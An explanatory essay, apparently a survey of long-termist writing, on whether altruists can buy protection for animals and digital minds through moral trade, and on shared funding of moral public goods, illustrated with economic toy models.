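# Whether altruistic minorities can buy protection for animals and digital minds when power is divided

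## What it would mean to buy protection for beings without power

Animals and digital minds have little or no say in how others treat them. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Whether any exist today is an open question. The term *unrepresented beings* covers both groups and means beings whose welfare may matter morally but who hold no power. Their treatment depends on power holders, the people, groups, states and AI systems that control a share of the world's resources. Some power holders are altruists, meaning that they would spend resources on the welfare of unrepresented beings. One proposal is that these altruists should pay the others to treat such beings well. Philosophers call this moral trade, and writers on the long-term future have begun to ask how much it could achieve in a multipolar world, where independent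 power holders share control and none can dictate to the rest.

### Why these beings cannot bargain for themselves

People who suffered discrimination have often won better treatment through their own protests, strikes and arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day and that chickens can't protest, strike or argue. Chickens also own nothing they could trade for better treatment.

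American courts have rejected every habeas corpus petition brought for animals by the Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit that seeks legal rights for highly intelligent animals. Habeas corpus is the procedure by which a court examines whether a detention is lawful. In Colorado, the group asked a court to move five elderly elephants from a zoo to a sanctuary. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) that only persons can use the procedure, however sophisticated an animal may be. The state's general definition of "person" includes corporations and trusts. The trial court had dismissed the case even though it accepted, taking the group's allegations as true, that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. It also found that the group had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. In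 February 2026 a Pennsylvania court dismissed a case about five elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo, and the Nonhuman Rights Project (2026) said it would appeal.

Some legislatures are also denying legal personhood to AI systems before anyone has sought it for them. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to both AI and nonhuman animals, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status, and Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay critical of these bills, gives a wider count of twelve states since 2022, with four laws passed. The essay lists Tennessee's bill as passed, while the Review lists it as pending.

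Unlike chickens, some digital minds could talk, reason and perhaps earn money. An AI system that controls its own resources is a power holder and can bargain for itself, but many digital minds may never be in that position. Forethought notes that designers could build them never to complain, even about servitude that was bad for them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that someone could create, imprison and mistreat such minds inside a computer, unseen by anyone outside. They do not think consent is a reliable safeguard, because if the market rewards compliance, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. And if digital minds could vote, anyone able to mass-produce minds that support a given cause could swamp an election.

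### Outvoting, persuading and buying

If unrepresented beings cannot act for themselves, altruists have to act for them. Altruists can try to outvote the other power holders, persuade them, or pay them.

Suppose ten farmers keep hens. Nine do not care how the hens live, and better housing would cost each of them $1,000 a year. The tenth cares a great deal and would spend up to $15,000 a year to see the other nine flocks decently housed. If the ten vote on a rule requiring better housing, she loses nine to one, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares. But she could pay the other nine a little over $9,000 a year in total to provide it, and they would all accept. A minority that would lose any vote can still buy the outcome it wants if it cares more about it than the sellers do and has the money. If she could spend only $5,000 a year, she could cover the costs of at most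 five farms, which is still more than the vote would give her.

A farmer who is paid to give his hens better housing has no reason to keep it up once the money stops, whereas one who is persuaded to care about them pays for the housing himself and goes on paying. But a buyer can start at once, even with sellers whose views she has no hope of changing.

Forethought compares an altruistic minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin that bears a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, and a few museums and sentimental owners will not sell, but he can end up with most of the coins because hardly anyone else wants them as much. However, such purchases depend on political rules, because a majority that can ban whatever it does not value can ban what the minority is trying to buy.

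### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defined moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views." In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to charities that help people in poor countries, but he eats meat, which he finds a bit more convenient, and he does not think animals matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will become a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time.

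Both gain by their own standards. Paul gives up a small convenience and moves several hundred dollars a year to a cause he cares about. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not give 1 percent of her income for the charities' sake alone, but by giving that modest sum she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

Ord also describes a simpler variant, in which Victoria pays people to become vegetarians. If someone is already undecided, or would not find the diet difficult, there is some sum that would leave them better off and that Victoria thinks worth paying. Ord calls this *mixed* moral trade because the seller gains only money or convenience, whereas in *pure* moral trade both sides regard the result as morally better. The mixed variant matters more for unrepresented beings because it does not require the seller to have a moral goal that the altruist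 could serve in return.

Such deals already happen in politics. Ord's best-known practical case is the independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the policy they care about most. So buying can take place inside a voting system, through the exchange of votes for policies.

Economists would call Victoria and Paul's deal a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. Ord applies the idea to moral views, scoring every way two parties could act, alone or together, on each party's view. An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better on one view and at least as good on the other. But a party who is free to refuse will turn down even a Pareto optimal option if it is worse, on that party's view, than the status quo, meaning whatever would happen without a deal. The status quo therefore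 limits what a buyer can get. Victoria has to pay for every improvement in housing if farmers may keep hens however they like, but she would have nothing to pay for if the law already required decent housing. A seller might also gain by making the status quo look worse. Ord gives the example of someone who sees no moral value in animals and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

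A trade can pass this test and do nothing for animals. Ord says moral trade is only sure to make things better "according to the views of the parties who make the exchange." Animals are not parties to the trade, and in Ord's account outsiders count only through their moral views, which chickens presumably do not have. The animals' interests therefore affect the trade only as far as Victoria understands and cares about them. If Paul gives up beef and eats more eggs from caged hens, he has kept his promise, and Victoria may be content with a change that leaves more animals suffering. A trade could even give up protection for animals. A power holder who cares a little about animals and a lot about forests might drop his opposition to a neighbour's factory farm in return for a nature reserve. Both would be better off by their own standards, so the deal would pass Ord's test.

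The same gap makes such deals hard to police. Someone who buys fruit will notice if it is rotten, but Victoria is not there when Paul has dinner, and the animals cannot report him. Ord calls this a problem of *factual trust* and suggests remedies such as periodic checks, or money placed in escrow that a party forfeits by cheating. Victoria also needs to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust* and thinks it is harder to establish, since even Paul may not know. For digital minds, the checks would have to cover what happens inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could have full access to the hardware, report any crime it found, and then discard its memory of everything else.

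### Power holders and their prices

Whether an altruist can buy protection, and for how much, depends first on what the seller wants. Three kinds of power holder need separate names:

- An *indifferent holder* gives the welfare of unrepresented beings no weight either way but does mind the cost of improving it. The nine farmers above are an example.
- A *competing holder* wants the same resources as the altruists for a purpose that cannot be combined with theirs, such as filling a galaxy with copies of himself where they would put flourishing minds of other kinds.
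- A *hostile holder* positively wants the harm, or objects in principle to the protection. A ruler who wants digital copies of his enemies to suffer is hostile in this sense.

People can object in principle without being cruel. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the record of the Idaho and Utah laws suggests that legislators thought personhood for anything other than a human would dilute the rights of humans. Someone who believes that might accept rules on how to treat AI systems, but an offer to cover the costs of AI personhood would not address their objection. The categories describe attitudes to a particular deal more than fixed types of people. For example, a farmer can be indifferent to how his hens live and still compete with altruists for land.

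A toy model in Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* divides power holders into "bodhisattvas", "easygoers", "rivals" and "destroyers". These correspond only loosely to altruists and to indifferent, competing and hostile holders. In the model, easygoers are defined by a limited appetite for resources, whatever they think of animals, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the whole future to zero.

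A seller's *reservation price* is the lowest payment he would accept. If better housing costs a farmer $1,000 a year and he cares about nothing else, his reservation price is $1,000 a year. A competing holder's price has to make up for the use he gives up. A hostile holder's price includes whatever the harm or the principle is worth to him, and he may have no price at all. A deal is possible only when the altruist would pay more than the reservation price. Bargaining then determines where the payment falls between that price and the most the altruist would pay, and Ord warns that a considerable part of the possible gain may be lost in the process.

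Prices also depend on how quickly extra resources lose value to a power holder as they acquire more. Someone with *diminishing preferences* values each extra unit less than the one before, as when a third house adds less to its owner's life than the first did. If their preferences are *linear*, every unit is worth the same to them, however many they already have. For example, someone who thinks 2,000 years of bliss is exactly twice as good as 1,000 has linear preferences over years of bliss.

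Suppose the value a holder gets from *x* units of resources is the square root of *x*. The first unit is worth 1 to her, and the hundredth is worth the square root of 100 minus the square root of 99, or about 0.05. An altruist could therefore buy the hundredth unit for little in return. If her preferences were linear, the altruist would have to offer as much for the hundredth unit as for the first. The same person can also show both patterns. Someone may soon have enough food and comfort and then spend everything else on a project for which he always wants more resources, so he could be easy to buy from at one level of wealth and difficult at a higher one.

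### Why advanced AI raises the question

Factory farming alone is reason enough to ask what protection altruists can buy, and advanced AI could raise the stakes because it may create vast numbers of unrepresented beings. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, and defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates put the chance that one will have been created at 20 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. If the first is created by 2040, the median estimates suggest that digital minds could match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of that date. The experts disagreed about whether these minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but they broadly expected the public to underestimate how much such minds could feel.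 Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably has too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important, so the figures are best read as showing what people close to the subject take seriously.

AI may also determine who controls resources for a long time. Forethought describes several ways power could become concentrated. A small group could use AI to stage a coup, automation could move income from workers to the owners of capital, or one country could come to dominate the rest. Under a single ruler who did not care about unrepresented beings, nobody else would have the resources to buy them protection. If many power holders remain, it is more likely that some of them are altruists, and Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts between them far more dependable than today's. Such contracts would help an altruist whose purchase had to last for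 centuries, but they would preserve bad bargains equally well.

The most hopeful view is that most power holders will be indifferent, so a small minority that cares can pay them to treat unrepresented beings well. A rival view is that everyone who cares even a little should contribute. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues for this using the idea of a *moral public good*, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. All of them benefit no matter who pays, so each is tempted to let the others pay. A third view, held by critics of payment, is that it gives people a reason to threaten harm they would otherwise have had no interest in. The disagreement is over what power holders want, what they can charge, how much protection altruists would have to buy, and how past purchases of protection turned out.

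## The case that a small caring minority is enough

The hopeful view rests on a short argument. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Most power holders are indifferent to the welfare of unrepresented beings.
2. It would cost them little to treat those beings well.
3. Altruists value good treatment at far more than it costs.
4. Altruists and indifferent holders can make deals and keep them.
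5. Altruists will therefore pay for good treatment, and most unrepresented beings will end up with it.

A few altruists can buy protection for animals and digital minds without changing anyone's mind about ethics. But they need enough money to cover the total cost, which depends on how many beings there are and how much the sellers charge.

### A single purchase

Suppose a power holder runs a group of digital workers at a cost of 100 a year. Running them humanely, for example by giving them rest and dropping a training method that distresses them, would cost 101. He is indifferent to how they feel, so he would make the change for any payment above 1 a year. An altruist would pay up to 20 a year for it, so any price between 1 and 20 leaves both better off.

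At a price of 5, the holder gains 4 and the altruist gains 15. At a price of 15, he gains 14 and she gains 5. The total gain is 19 either way, because the price only moves money from one to the other. There would be no deal if his reservation price were above 20, the most she would pay. It would be 25 if humane treatment cost 125 a year, and 31 if he enjoyed the workers' misery and valued that enjoyment at 30.

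The altruist doesn't have to buy the computers, because the same machines can do the holder's work and support lives she thinks are good. She pays only the difference of 1, plus whatever margin he can get out of her, instead of the full 101. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call two moral views *resource-compatible* when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Their example is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which would suit people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. Humane digital labour would similarly satisfy both the altruist and the holder, as long as the workers' welfare doesn't interfere with the work.

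### Why the premises might be true

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that future decision-makers could want a vast range of things, very few of which are the exact opposite of what an altruist wants. A future power holder who doesn't share the altruist's values is therefore much more likely to be indifferent to them than to oppose them. Factory farming fits this pattern, because people developed it to eat meat and the harm to animals was a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that sadistic and vengeful preferences exist today, though they think most of the preferences people have about others are kind. A count of possible preferences is weak evidence about real ones, because history and competition decide who ends up with power.

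Good treatment may be cheaper for digital minds than for animals. A designer who finds a humane way to run one digital worker could copy it to a million others for very little, while farmers have to build better housing one farm at a time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom stress that anyone with enough hardware can quickly make exact copies of software. They also suggest that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", which get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, an imbalance that designers of digital minds would not have to reproduce. But they also admit that nobody knows how well or badly a digital mind would fare by default. Humane treatment could be expensive if frightened workers turned out to be the most productive.

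Forethought describes an argument that altruists' willingness to pay will grow as people get richer. Most people soon run short of good ways to spend money on themselves, but there is nearly always somebody else to help. Suppose a woman values an extra dollar spent on herself at 100 divided by the amount she already spends on herself, and always values an extra dollar spent on others at 0.001. The two are equal when she spends $100,000 on herself. She gives nothing away if her income is $50,000, but gives away 99.9 percent of it if her income is $100 million, although her values are the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that advanced AI could make the people in charge millions or even billions of times richer than people today, so even weak concern for others could direct most of their spending.

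So far, billionaires give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their combined wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 percent, that would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the capital, and billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. This counts against the idea that wealth will make most people generous. It weakens the argument for a caring minority much less, because that argument needs only a few altruists who are willing to spend heavily on paying people who don't share their altruism.

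Finally, the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and keep to them. In the example above, the deal's total gain is 19, so a lawyer's bill of 30 would prevent it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI would remove most of this difficulty. Each power holder could have an enormous number of AI delegates looking for deals that benefit both sides, including deals too small for a person to bother with. The costs of negotiating would be tiny compared with the gains, and the contracts could be "iron-clad". These are predictions about systems that don't exist yet, and the argument depends heavily on them because it is hard to check what happens inside private computers.

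### Where the idea came from

An early version of this case was about what altruists could do with their own resources. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) compared two reasons for optimism about the very long run. One is that self-interested people will bargain and create a world that is good to live in. The other is that some people will be altruistic and will deliberately use their influence to make the world better. Christiano put more weight on the altruists, and thought they would be responsible for most of the value in the world "even if they controlled only 1% of the resources."

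This is a strong claim, because 1 percent of resources can produce more than half of the value only if each unit in altruistic hands does over 99 times as much good as a unit in other hands. Christiano's reason was that self-interested people have little motive to create as many people as they could, or to make sure that those people are happy. They might fill the universe with machinery that experiences nothing, or with minds that crave survival and feel no joy. Altruists would try to avoid both outcomes. He called his answer on this point "mostly vague hand-waving", and it assumes that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

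Christiano was more confident that altruists would gain influence over time. He argued that competition rewards patience, though people often assume it rewards selfishness. Someone who wants a happy universe in a thousand years has just as much reason to survive and gather resources now as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about the distant future may have more children, or use their political influence for lasting institutions instead of immediate victories.

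Small differences in saving would take a long time to matter. Suppose altruists start with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 5 percent a year, while everyone else spends a little more and their wealth grows by 4 percent. The altruists would own half of everything after about 480 years. Nothing like this has happened in history, and Christiano thought this was because humans are bad at passing on their values. Children form their own views, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff who gradually pull it back towards everyone else's opinions. Machines could copy their values exactly, so he thought patience would finally pay off. However, patient people need not be altruists, and the most important decisions may come long before patience pays off.

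Altruists might also be able to offset bad treatment they can't stop. Suppose a games company runs simulated characters who really suffer. If private property survives and nobody bans the practice, an altruist could use her own computers to create happy minds. This might take little computing power, because she can design her minds solely for happiness, while the company designs its characters to entertain players and their pain is a by-product. If each unit of computing produces 10 units of suffering for the company and 1,000 units of happiness for her, one of her machines can offset a hundred of the company's. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for similar reasons that minds built for their own welfare would matter more, per unit of resources, than minds built to do a job. But they note that the same logic applies to anyone who deliberately builds minds to suffer, so a single sadist could undo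 a lot of offsetting.

In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that even if most people care little about digital beings, the minority who do care could bargain with the majority and raise those beings' welfare considerably, if this is cheap enough to do. They offer this as one illustration of how much moral trade could achieve, and they don't estimate what good treatment would cost. The minority they have in mind could be as small as one person in a million. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the essay with others in the same series, puts this at about 8,000 people in today's population. A group with so small a share of the world's wealth could not come close to covering a 1 percent rise in everyone else's costs, so it would need either much cheaper improvements or something else to trade.

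### Trading nearby space for distant galaxies

That something else might be location. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways power holders could value the same resources differently, even with very advanced technology. Some will be more willing than others to wait for resources. Some will accept a risk that others want to avoid, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. And some will care far more about the space around our sun than about anything further away.

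Suppose a homebody and an altruist each own ten nearby star systems and ten distant galaxies. The homebody values each additional nearby system less, so ten are worth 100 to him and twenty are worth 150. His ten galaxies together are worth only 1, because he will never visit them. The altruist wants as many flourishing minds as possible, wherever they are, so a galaxy with billions of stars is worth billions of times as much to her as a single star system. If he trades his galaxies for her nearby systems, his total rises from 101 to 150. She gives up ten star systems, which she will hardly miss, and doubles the number of galaxies in which she can create good lives.

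Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* reaches much the same result by modelling an auction. People who value each additional resource less than the last bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, while everything further out stays cheap. An altruist with ordinary means could then buy an enormous amount of space, unless someone else who wants a lot of space bids for it too.

How readily power holders would trade away distant galaxies depends on how soon extra resources stop mattering much to them. Shulman and Bostrom have suggested that in an economy run mostly by digital minds, having 0.01 percent of the resources might be 90 percent as good for humans as having all of them. If power holders felt that way, they would trade nearly everything for a small gain closer to home. *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, a post on the Effective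 Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain how they get from great wealth to that figure. It adds that Bostrom had earlier doubted that extra resources would make so little difference to a human living among digital minds.

MacAskill has also put the idea into fiction. *Afterwards*, a short story that accompanies the book *What We Owe the Future*, describes a world that divides up the universe before anyone leaves Earth. People first agree to leave alone any galaxy with even a 1 percent chance of developing advanced life, which rules out a third of the 20 billion within reach. They share the rest equally among the 12 billion people then alive, so everyone gets slightly more than one galaxy. A long period of debate and trade follows. It produces no agreement about ethics, but it does produce three broad groups:

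- The Alliance, the largest, wants its members to be free to live as they see fit. Some of them make art out of gas clouds, and others build computers the size of planets.
- The Psychonauts believe that the purpose of life is to end suffering and enjoy bliss. They don't mind waiting billions of years to arrive, so they trade for almost half of the most distant galaxies.
- The Ecologists, the smallest group, stay on Earth and restore it. They treat all sentient creatures as equal citizens and have mostly abolished disease, parasites and hunger among animals.

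In MacAskill's story, each group gets nearly everything it wants. The story starts from an equal division that everyone respects, so no one has to win the distant galaxies by force or buy them from a single ruler. The animals do well because the people who stay on Earth happen to care about them. The Psychonauts, who want to end suffering, do not pay anyone to protect animals, and MacAskill describes no rule about how Alliance members must treat the minds inside their planet-sized computers.

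### Creating good lives and protecting beings held by others

Writers on moral trade often fail to distinguish between creating good lives with resources an altruist owns and protecting beings that live on someone else's. Christiano's 1 percent, the offsetting of unhappy simulations and the Psychonauts' galaxies are all examples of creating good lives. Only buying humane conditions for another resource holder's workers protects anyone who would otherwise suffer.

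The swap between the homebody and the altruist shows the difference. Suppose the homebody runs a million badly treated digital workers in every star system he uses, and never uses his distant galaxies. The swap increases the number of these workers from 10 million to 20 million. The altruist may have created trillions of happy minds in her new galaxies, and if she simply adds up welfare, she will consider the deal a great success, even though those minds do nothing to help the workers.

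Brauner and Grosse-Holz openly assume that happiness in one place can make up for misery in another. They distinguish "sentient tools", minds created to do a job, from minds created for the sake of their own welfare. They think the happy minds could plausibly outweigh the harm even if most future agents were completely indifferent to their tools. They also say that a little concern for the tools "could go a long way", which is much closer to the case for paid protection, but their optimism about the future doesn't depend on anyone acting on that concern. Someone who puts preventing suffering first could accept all their predictions and still regard the outcome as terrible.

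In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade later led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. In his summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he calls trade and compromise the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. But his claim that these arguments raise the expected value comfortably above 1 percent sets aside s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), which he calls a big caveat. The estimate therefore leaves out much of what someone mainly concerned about the mistreatment of digital minds would want to know.

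An altruist could still secure protection through trade in space. The homebody gains 49 from the swap, so he would agree to it even if she insisted that he treat all his workers decently, as long as he lost less than 49 by doing so. In effect, she would give up ten star systems that she barely values in exchange for the workers' welfare. Forethought says in a note that altruists get the most for their resources when they lose little by giving the other side what it wants, or when the other side loses little by giving them what they want. Both are true here. This is probably the best answer to the worry that a tiny minority could never have enough to trade for anyone's protection, because it doesn't need to own much of what it cares about most.

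The condition would be harder to enforce than the swap itself. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine most of this bargaining happening before people settle space widely, so the parties would be exchanging claims to places that nobody has reached. After the swap, the altruist would have to be able to check on the homebody's workers for as long as he keeps them, and act if he breaks his word. Her offer also works only on people who want more space near home. A holder who already has all he wants there would need a different offer, and one who wants the distant galaxies for himself would not give them up for so little.

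## The case for shared funding by many people who care a little

An altruist who buys protection has to care enough to pay for it herself. Perhaps few people care that much about animals or digital minds, but a majority may care a little. Under a rival proposal, each of them would pay a share towards better treatment on condition that the others did the same, so no contributor would have to think the result worth its full price.

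### From poor relief to moral public goods

Economists first made this argument about poverty. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) traces it to Milton Friedman. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman wrote that poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief no matter who paid for it. He argued that people might all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but would give less without that assurance. He thought public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

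Hochman and Rodgers (1969) modeled this idea formally in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff's income rises. A transfer from Mutt to Jeff can then leave both better off, so redistribution need not be what Hochman and Rodgers called "legalized Robin Hood activity". With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. In a large population, each rich person can free-ride by leaving the giving to others. Hochman and Rodgers suggested that the temptation to free-ride might be the reason for having a government at all.

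Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, imagined a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. An extra dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but a noble gives each peasant's welfare only a millionth of the weight he gives his own. He therefore values a dollar given away at a hundredth of a dollar kept. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000, which he values at ten times the dollar he loses. So nobles who would never give to charity would vote for the tax, and on these numbers they would want it to take about 45 percent of their income.

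### A thousandfold gain

Forethought applies the same reasoning to a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Forethought calls this shared good "consensium". Each person values a galaxy of his own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

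If each person decides alone, he fills his galaxy with copies of himself and gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create consensium instead, each gets only a thousandth as much from any one galaxy, but he gets it from a million galaxies, so his total is 1,000. Everyone is better off by his own standards without having become less selfish.

More generally, let *m* be the weight a person puts on a dollar spent on the shared good, compared with a dollar spent on his private one. If *N* people each move a dollar to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains *m* times *N*. They break even when *N* is 1/*m*, so the agreement needs at least that many contributors. In the galaxy example *m* is 0.001, so it needs at least 1,000 people. If only 500 joined, each would end up with half of what he started with.

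Other kinds of moral trade offer much smaller gains to people with linear preferences. Suppose one galaxy owner cares about pleasure and another about freedom, and both agree to create societies that are blissful and free. Each then gets nearly full value from two galaxies instead of one, which at most doubles what he had. A hundredfold gain would need a society that was close to ideal on a hundred different moral views, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. People who fund a shared good don't need such a compromise, because they already want the same thing.

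Forethought's second model adds ordinary needs. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

where *x* is what he spends on basic needs, *y* is what he spends on simulations of himself, and *g* is what everybody together spends on consensium. The results depend on who decides and whether they act together:

| Who decides | Basic needs | Simulations | Consensium |
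|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once someone has spent $400 on basic needs, another dollar spent on them is worth only 0.025 to him, the same as a dollar of simulations. A ruler therefore spends $400 on basic needs and everything else on simulations. People who each have $10,000 and act separately make the same choice, so each spends $9,600 on simulations. When they act together, each dollar that one person gives is matched by a dollar from everyone else. Together these dollars buy $10 billion of consensium, which is worth 0.05 to him, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. He then spends only $100 on basic needs and gives the other $9,900.

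This result depends on the number of people passing a threshold, which is 5 billion in this model because each person values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium. If 4 billion people shared the same wealth, a dollar from each would be worth only 0.02 to any one of them, and they would spend nothing on consensium. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible.

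### Humane treatment as the shared good

Forethought cites ending factory farming as an example of a moral public good, and protecting digital workers could be another. Suppose 10,000 power holders each run a group of digital workers, and humane treatment would cost each holder 1 a year. Each holder values humane treatment of any one group, his own or another's, at 0.001 a year, so none would pay 1 to improve only his own group's treatment. But if all 10,000 made the change, each would pay 1 and get something he values at 10. They could do this by agreeing to a common rule, without an altruist having to pay them a total of 10,000 a year.

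If the holders give the workers no weight at all, *m* is zero, and no number of contributors is large enough. This is the main difference from purchase by a minority, which works best on holders like these. Shared funding needs a great many people who care somewhat, but none of them has to care intensely.

Real populations may be mixed, in which case people who care a little could pool their money and buy humane treatment for workers from those who don't care. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 holders have the weak concern just described and 6,000 are indifferent. The 4,000 could treat their own workers humanely and cover the other 6,000's costs of doing the same, for a total of 2.5 each. All 10,000 groups of workers would then have humane conditions, which is worth 10 to each contributor. This assumes the indifferent holders don't demand more than their costs. With only 500 contributors, each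 would have to pay 20 for the same gain of 10, so the plan would fail.

### What the contributors would choose to fund

Once a group passes the threshold, stronger concern changes little, because its members already give nearly everything beyond their basic needs. Forethought concludes that how much people care may matter less than what they care about. People may especially value minds like their own, so a fund under human control might create societies of happy humans even if other minds would get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources. People might also agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which Forethought considers worthless. If a group openly shares a goal, outsiders can also threaten that goal.

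Some people would do better by their own standards in a smaller group. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of spending on copies of himself at 1, on his nation at 0.01, and on consensium at 0.0001. A tenth of the world's 10 billion people share his nationalism. If the 1 billion nationalists fund the nation together, each unit he gives is worth 10 million to him. If all 10 billion people fund consensium, each unit he gives is worth only 1 million to him, so he joins the nationalists.

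Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts only limited moral agreement in the future. People with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy today, but these things are useful for almost any goal. Better lives for hens do little to help most people get anything else they want. Today's agreement about health and wealth is therefore weak evidence that a large majority will one day want to pay for the welfare of animals or digital minds.

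### Why each contributor would rather stay out

Each of the million galaxy owners would do best if the others created consensium while he filled his own galaxy with copies of himself. He would get about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Nobody can stop him from benefiting, because all he wants is for consensium to exist. Some public goods can be partly funded by charging users. Harbour fees may once have helped to pay for lighthouses, for example, because ports could charge arriving ships. But there is no similar way to charge people who value a reduction in hens' suffering.

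Committed altruists face the same temptation. Suppose six of them would each pay up to $30,000 a year to get a county's hens out of cages, and the farmers will do it for $100,000. The change is worth $180,000 to the six together, but none of them would buy it alone. They arrange a meeting where whoever comes will split the bill. Four people are enough, at $25,000 each. An altruist who expects four others to come can stay home and still get what she wants, and if she expects only two others, coming would achieve nothing. She changes the outcome only if exactly three others come. If all six decide independently, with the same probability of coming, and find coming and staying away equally attractive, each comes about 32 percent of the time. At least four then come, and the hens get out of their cages, in only about 8 percent of cases.

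Dixit and Olson (1997) analysed this kind of situation in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* The Coase theorem holds that voluntary agreements lead to efficient outcomes if enforcing them costs nothing. Dixit and Olson objected that people must first decide whether to take part, and only those who do will bargain. In their model of a public good, outcomes ranged from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs were enough to prevent the efficient one. They also outlined a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency.

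*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two replies from defenders of the theorem. The first is that the theorem assumes well-defined property rights, and a good that everyone can enjoy without paying violates that assumption. This may save the theorem, but it doesn't help fund protection for hens. The second is that the model has efficient outcomes, and it isn't clear why people would fail to reach them. This reply has some support from a laboratory study, *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016). Groups in the study fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly when the groups were larger. Letting people talk beforehand made little difference. Another experiment, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm), had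 less encouraging results for voluntary coalitions, but groups often came close to the best possible result when everyone had to take part in the negotiations.

Deals between two parties are less likely to fail than deals among several. In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, bargaining between two people is efficient even if either can refuse to take part, but bargaining among three or more can fail. One rich altruist who deals with one power holder therefore avoids the problem. A minority of 8,000 altruists who all want the same digital workers protected still faces it, unless one of them is willing to pay for everything.

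### Taxes or contracts

Even a reliable contract binds only the people who sign it, and a free-rider gains by not signing. Forethought at first hoped that the reliable contracts it expects from superintelligent AI could solve this problem.

The obvious way to share the funding is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, a single refusal stops it, whether because the person is irrational or because the organiser has misjudged what he wants. A lower threshold again tempts people to leave the paying to others. Forethought considers a case in which 1,000 people value consensium at 1 percent of their private good. Each can sign a contract to pay $1, which takes effect if at least 900 sign. Success would give each person $9 worth of value for his dollar. But a signature makes a difference only when exactly 899 others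 sign. If more do, the signer pays $1 towards a contract that would have taken effect without him, and if fewer do, the contract fails anyway. When everyone signs with the same probability, the equilibrium probability is about 89.5 percent, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

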